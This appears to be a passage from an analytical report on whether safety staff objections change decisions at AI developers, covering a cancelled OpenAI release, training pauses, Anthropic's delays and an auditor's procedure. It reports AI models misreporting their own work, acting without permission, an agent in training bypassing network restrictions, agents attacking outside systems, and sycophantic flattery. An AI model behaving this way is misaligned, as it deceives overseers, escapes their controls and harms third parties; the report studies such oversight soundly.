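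The connection between her concern and his decision is the hardest part to establish. An email in which he gives the three escapes as his reason would help, but people tend to give the most respectable of their reasons. How the company spends the two weeks is better evidence. She probably changed the decision if the company finishes the tests on longer tasks, and probably didn't if everyone works on the customer's billing system.

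How much an outsider can learn from a delay also depends on what executives who ignored their safety staff would have done. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that the executives heed the staff or ignore them, and the company then withdraws a model that is dangerous and unpopular with trial users. Executives who heed the staff might do this 90 per cent of the time, and executives who ignore them 60 per cent of the time. The withdrawal then raises the probability that they heed the staff only from 50 to 60 per cent. If the dangerous model were instead popular and profitable, the figures might be 50 and 5 per cent, and a withdrawal would raise the probability to about 91 per cent. An outsider therefore learns most from cases in which holding back was expensive and served no purpose other than safety.

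### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to providing all three pieces of evidence. The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026, but The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was less truthful with users than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, according to the Journal, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi.

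By cancelling the release, OpenAI gave up a more capable model. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the model wrote better, handled complex jobs on its own and was less likely to give up on hard ones. The company's next steps also fit the concern about deception. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI would look for the cause, keep the same base model and use further reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour.

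It is less clear who decided. Jain explained the decision in public but did not claim to have made it. In July, Jain had become interim head of safety systems, and the safety teams had come under a new vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. OpenAI's 2025 framework has no threshold for a model that misreports its own work, so the Safety Advisory Group may not have had to consider the matter.

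Altman told CNBC that OpenAI often builds a model, finds it below standard, improves it and releases it later, according to 杨 in *Altman：GPT-6.1 Astra安全不达标*, a Chinese news report. Reporter.gr's *Άλτμαν*, a Greek account of the same interview, reports that he called the cancelled model "a little worse" on some safety tests and said the decision was closer to excessive caution. If he is right, the cancellation was partly ordinary quality control, because customers don't want an agent that lies about its work either. It would then be little evidence of what OpenAI does when a safety concern conflicts with what customers want.

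Publicity explains the timing of the announcement better than it explains the decision to cancel. The news came on 28 September, a day before OpenAI's developer conference, and Reece (2026), in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*, guesses that the company arranged the article to prepare developers for disappointment. But a company that cared only about publicity would presumably have preferred to launch the model. Legal pressure is a more serious rival explanation. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight.

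The cancellation may also have done OpenAI fairly little commercial harm. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and two more GPT-6 models the week before, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. However, Reece thought some customers were already moving to Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The case is good evidence that test results can stop a release at OpenAI when the fault also makes the product worse. Most of the public account comes from OpenAI, so the dated test reports and the launch plan would make the evidence stronger.

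### OpenAI's pauses in training

OpenAI paused training twice that summer and autumn. In August it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Help Net Security reports that it did so because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that the Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. The new security requirements caused significant costs and delays, so OpenAI did not do this only for show.

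But the case is weaker evidence that OpenAI acts on concerns raised by its own staff. Two employees had warned executives about monitoring months earlier, and the tests went ahead. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its agents attacked another company and that company disclosed the attack, which suggests that the attack, rather than the warning, changed the decision. The evidence about Astra is more encouraging, because it came from OpenAI's own assessment and the company tightened the rules for Astra before releasing the model. The framework already had a Critical threshold, so the people who raised the alarm could point to an existing standard.

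Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September an agent in training bypassed its network restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool-using work for its most capable models, and said GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate case.

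This pause is useful evidence of how quickly OpenAI stopped. Its teams apparently took about five times the 30 minutes that its August rule allows. The company has not publicly said who ordered the wider pause, and it was also dealing with reports that its agents had targeted government websites. It remains unknown whether its executives would have paused everything because a researcher was worried, if there had been no escape that they would have to disclose.

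### Claude Mythos and Gemini 4 Argon

A company can also hold a model back by limiting who may use it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, so that they could repair flaws in widely used software before attackers found them. Anthropic's own researchers had supplied the evidence by showing how well the model could find and exploit such flaws. The company wrote in its system card, the safety report published with the model, that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. Anthropic was therefore more cautious than its policy required, though it is unclear whether the safety staff proposed the restriction or only provided the results.

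Anthropic had reasons besides safety to restrict access to Mythos. The model was expensive to run, demand for the company's existing models had outgrown its computing power, and withholding a model as too dangerous to sell attracts a lot of attention. Anthropic also believed it was ahead of its rivals, so it risked losing fewer customers by waiting. Because it had announced no date for a general release, it is hard to say what the restriction delayed.

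The same system card describes a smaller hold that is easier to trace. For the first time, Anthropic set aside 24 hours for an internal review of the model's behaviour before letting its staff use an early version widely. A day is very little time, but the review addressed a specific concern, that the model might damage the company's own systems.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 with restricted initial access, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*. Google does not appear to have identified an internal objection or named the person who chose the restriction. Companies often begin with a few customers because they are short of chips or want to find bugs. Without a recorded concern or an earlier plan, Argon's limited release provides almost no evidence for or against the idea that safety concerns changed Google's decision.

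### Anthropic's delay and its older promise

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would start pre-training its next model in January instead of November. Mathur reports that, according to Amodei, no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted better protection for its model weights and better alignment. Amodei presented the delay as Anthropic's own initiative and did not point to an objection that had changed the plan. Outsiders cannot tell whether his safety staff had asked for a delay or, if they had, how long a delay they wanted.

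Many people at the company were certainly worried. Six days earlier, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) had reported on those fears, drawing on more than two dozen sources. The article can't have caused the delay, because Anthropic had already delayed pre-training when it was published, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. But the fears it described may have contributed.

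Six weeks is a long delay in an industry where, as Amodei said, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But some of the work also protects Anthropic's trade secrets from competitors. The announcement came 11 days after a share sale that raised $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, so it could no longer reduce the proceeds. In the same essay, Amodei also asked for laws that would slow everyone, and Anthropic's own delay makes that request sound more sincere.

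IANS reports two smaller decisions that may be better evidence. Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models because they had not met its standards, and it limited internal use of another while testing continued. In each case, an auditor should be able to compare the model's test result with a dated decision.

Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

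Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may become less safe. It also said that dangerous capabilities were harder to measure than it had hoped, that governments had done little, and that no company acting alone could meet some of the policy's highest requirements. It promised public safety roadmaps and regular risk reports instead.

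These are serious reasons, and a promise that a company expects to break is worth little. There is no public record of Anthropic's safety staff objecting to the change, so it isn't a case of executives overruling them. But it does change how they can argue for a pause. Under the old rule, they could point to a missing safeguard. Now they may also have to show that Anthropic is far enough ahead of its rivals to pause. That depends on the rivals' unreleased models, which safety staff know no more about than anyone else at the company.

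The later delays were therefore largely voluntary, and Anthropic made them from a strong position. They could mean that the company heeds safety concerns generally, or only when it is ahead. A long delay while a competitor was selling a better model would help show which is true.

### Objections that did not stop a launch

Outsiders rarely learn about objections that failed, since neither side has much reason to publish them. In April 2023, however, Nico Grant and Karen Weise reported in The New York Times that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had tried in March to stop the launch of the company's Bard chatbot, because they thought it produced inaccurate and dangerous statements. Their director, Jen Gennai, edited their risk report, and according to the Times she removed their recommendation against launching and played down the dangers. She replied that reviewers were not supposed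 to say whether to proceed because Bard was an experiment, and that she had corrected mistakes and added further risks. Google released Bard to a limited number of users.

Anyone with both versions of the report could settle much of this dispute. The case also shows why a company should keep the original objection. With only the edited version, a later reader would have found a list of risks but no sign that anybody had wanted to stop.

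OpenAI described the other case in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The update scored well and trial users liked it, so OpenAI released it. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to let testers' impressions block a release even when the metrics looked good.

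In this case, OpenAI gave measured results more weight than testers' judgment. It later admitted the mistake and changed its approach to launches, which is the best reason to take the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra seriously. But test scores supported the concern about GPT-6.1 Astra, so a tester who has only a feeling may still be overruled.

### What employees have told researchers

Researchers have interviewed people who tried to influence decisions about AI from inside companies, though mostly before the current laboratories became so large. Bogdana Rakova, Jingying Yang, Henriette Cramer and Rumman Chowdhury interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Many described work that began only after bad publicity or outside pressure, and depended more on volunteers than on anyone's official duties. They wanted reviews to be a normal part of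 development, with clear responsibility for acting on them.

Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed about 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), mainly employees whose job was to bring ethics into product development. Their companies had policies on AI ethics, but these often had little connection with what product teams did. The interviewees struggled to get attention in organisations built around product launches, could not easily express their concerns as metrics, and lost contacts and knowledge whenever their companies reorganised teams. People who raised problems often took some personal risk.

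David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 for *It's about power* (2023). Many of them did not work on AI. The engineers readily recognised ethical problems, which ranged from bugs to military uses of their work, but even fairly senior people often lacked the power to resolve them. Insecure jobs and company incentives limited what they could do.

None of these studies used a random sample, and people who had been frustrated may have been more willing to talk. The studies are best read as evidence about the past, because the interviewees were mostly concerned with issues such as fairness and privacy, and few had authority comparable to that of OpenAI's safety staff, who can now pause a run.

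No later survey seems to ask a representative sample of staff at the leading AI developers whether their safety objections change decisions. The closest evidence is Mills's reporting. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some of her sources thought the problems could still be fixed and others wanted training to stop. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* adds that multiple employees thought their executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks. OpenAI and Anthropic together employ more than 9,000 people, so Mills's two dozen sources are about 0.3 per cent of them. Their accounts are enough to show that the worry exists, but they are far too few to estimate how common it is.

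### People who left and people who stayed

Much of the public evidence comes from people who resigned. They can speak more freely, but they are not typical of their former colleagues. Suppose that 40 of 100 safety employees think the company ignores their concerns, and that half of those 40 leave, along with 3 of the other 60. Then 20 of the 23 who left (87 per cent) think the company ignores concerns, compared with 20 of the 77 who stayed (26 per cent). Even if everyone answers honestly, neither group gives the original figure of 40 per cent. If half of the 20 unhappy people who stayed hide their opinion, only 13 per cent of the remaining employees will tell an interviewer that the company ignores concerns.

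People who left also have to justify the sacrifice to themselves, and their knowledge goes out of date. David Robinson saw 12 OpenAI launches from the inside, so his complaint that the launch schedule left too little room for care deserves considerable weight. It is weaker evidence about whether the safety reviews OpenAI described in November work any better. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* also mentions Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI, who puts the chance of human extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50 per cent. An investigator can check Robinson's complaint against the launch dates, but has no similar way to check Irving's forecast.

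People who stay know what the company is doing now, but they depend on it for their pay and may have grown used to practices that would startle a newcomer. A safety employee who has spent three years trying to change the company from within will want to believe the effort has worked. Jain's account of GPT-6.1 Astra is first-hand, but it is also what one would expect an employee to say in an interview about their employer.

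An investigator can reduce these biases by interviewing people from both groups separately about the same decision and requesting documents that predate it. People who left for reasons such as moving to another city are especially useful, because they are free to talk and did not leave over the company's conduct.

### A procedure for an auditor

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a simple test of whether a company's account of its own control is worth anything. It must contain four things:

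- a named owner, meaning a person and not a committee or a job title;
- the date on which the arrangement came, or will come, into force;
- a number that somebody else can measure;
- a stop that the company has used, or has tested while an independent observer watched, or else an honest statement that it has done neither.

OpenAI's public account of GPT-6.1 Astra would fall short. The company stopped a release and announced the stop on a known date, but it apparently didn't name a decision maker or publish the number of failed tests. The September pause is better documented, with times for the alert and the stop, but it also has no named decision maker.

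Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most revealing number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before anyone had to use a stop. Many stops could mean that people are vigilant or that problems keep getting through the earlier stages. They also want companies to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Three of them work on tools for this kind of review and would gain if companies adopted it. They acknowledge this interest, and they also acknowledge that nothing they cite establishes that their proposals will work.

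An auditor with access to a company's records could apply the test like this:

1. Make a list of decisions without relying on the company's own. Launch dates, records from the computing clusters and board minutes will reveal some that nobody entered in the register, including early choices such as which tests to run.
2. Ask each named owner whether the decision was really theirs and whether they could have refused. If the research leader says that the chief executive decided, and the chief executive says that he only followed the research leader's advice, the company has no owner for that decision.
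3. Put the objection, the decision and any change in order, using emails and system logs that none of the people involved can edit. An objection that someone wrote up after the decision can't have influenced it.
4. Look for other reasons. Interview the objector and the owner separately, ask each what would have happened without the objection, and check whether a customer, a regulator or a shortage of chips was already delaying the plan.
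5. Test the stop without warning, preferably at night, and time it from the alert to the moment the model halts. Compare the result with the company's own rule.
6. Search for missing objections. Pick test reports at random, find results that nobody has explained, and ask the people who wrote them, in private, whether they told anyone.

The last step takes the most time, so a company that wants a quick certificate will be tempted to skip it. An auditor who can't do everything should review fewer decisions rather than skip this step. A register is easiest to keep tidy when nobody objects, so a tidy register alone doesn't show that safety concerns change decisions.

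### Forty decisions

Suppose the invented company keeps such a register for a year and records 40 decisions. Safety staff object to 12 of them. The company changes the decision after five of the objections, answers four in writing without making a change, and leaves three unanswered.

| Kind of decision | Decisions | Objections | Followed by a change | Answered, no change | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
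| Test plans and environments | 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Starting or continuing training | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Internal deployment | 10 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Release | 8 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

All three safety objections to test plans led to a change, but such objections are usually easy to accept. Only two of the other nine (22 per cent) led to a change. The company could still truthfully announce that 42 per cent of all safety objections led to a change and 75 per cent led to a change or a written answer, which would give a more flattering impression.

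The training row deserves the most attention because safety staff raised one objection in 12 decisions, and nobody answered it. The training runs may have been uneventful, or the staff may have heard about them too late to object. The auditor can find out by checking when the staff first received each training plan.

The three unanswered objections are failures even if nothing went wrong afterwards, and the register lists who went ahead without giving a reason. Someone should also read the four written answers, in case each is just "risk accepted".

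A plan that changes after an objection may have changed for another reason, since plans also change when nobody objects. Suppose that 7 of the 28 uncontested decisions (25 per cent) changed before they took effect, compared with 5 of the 12 contested ones (42 per cent). If objections had no influence and the 12 changes fell at random among the 40 decisions, five or more would fall among the contested ones about a quarter of the time, so chance could explain the difference. Contested plans are also likely to have more wrong with them, so more of them would change anyway. The auditor therefore has to read the five cases to find out why each plan changed. If one change was already scheduled before the objection and another happened because chips arrived late, only three of the 12 objections made a difference.

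The register also doesn't show whether the objections were right. If all 12 were mistaken, accepting them would have wasted the company's time, and rejecting them would not have made it less safe. Testing reviewers' accuracy with planted faults would reveal more about this than another year of entries.

The published figure also leaves out concerns that people kept to themselves. If another 12 concerns never reached the register and changed nothing, the company acted on 5 out of 24, or 21 per cent. The published figure could even rise if staff are afraid to speak up, because they may raise only the objections they expect the company to accept.

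Managers could inflate the success rate of objections from 42 to 68 per cent by encouraging ten trivial ones and accepting them all, without changing anything important. The auditor should therefore record the days of delay or computing time each change required, and compare that with what the objector asked for. Otherwise, a tester who wanted two weeks and got an extra paragraph in the release notes will appear in the register only as someone whose objection led to a change.
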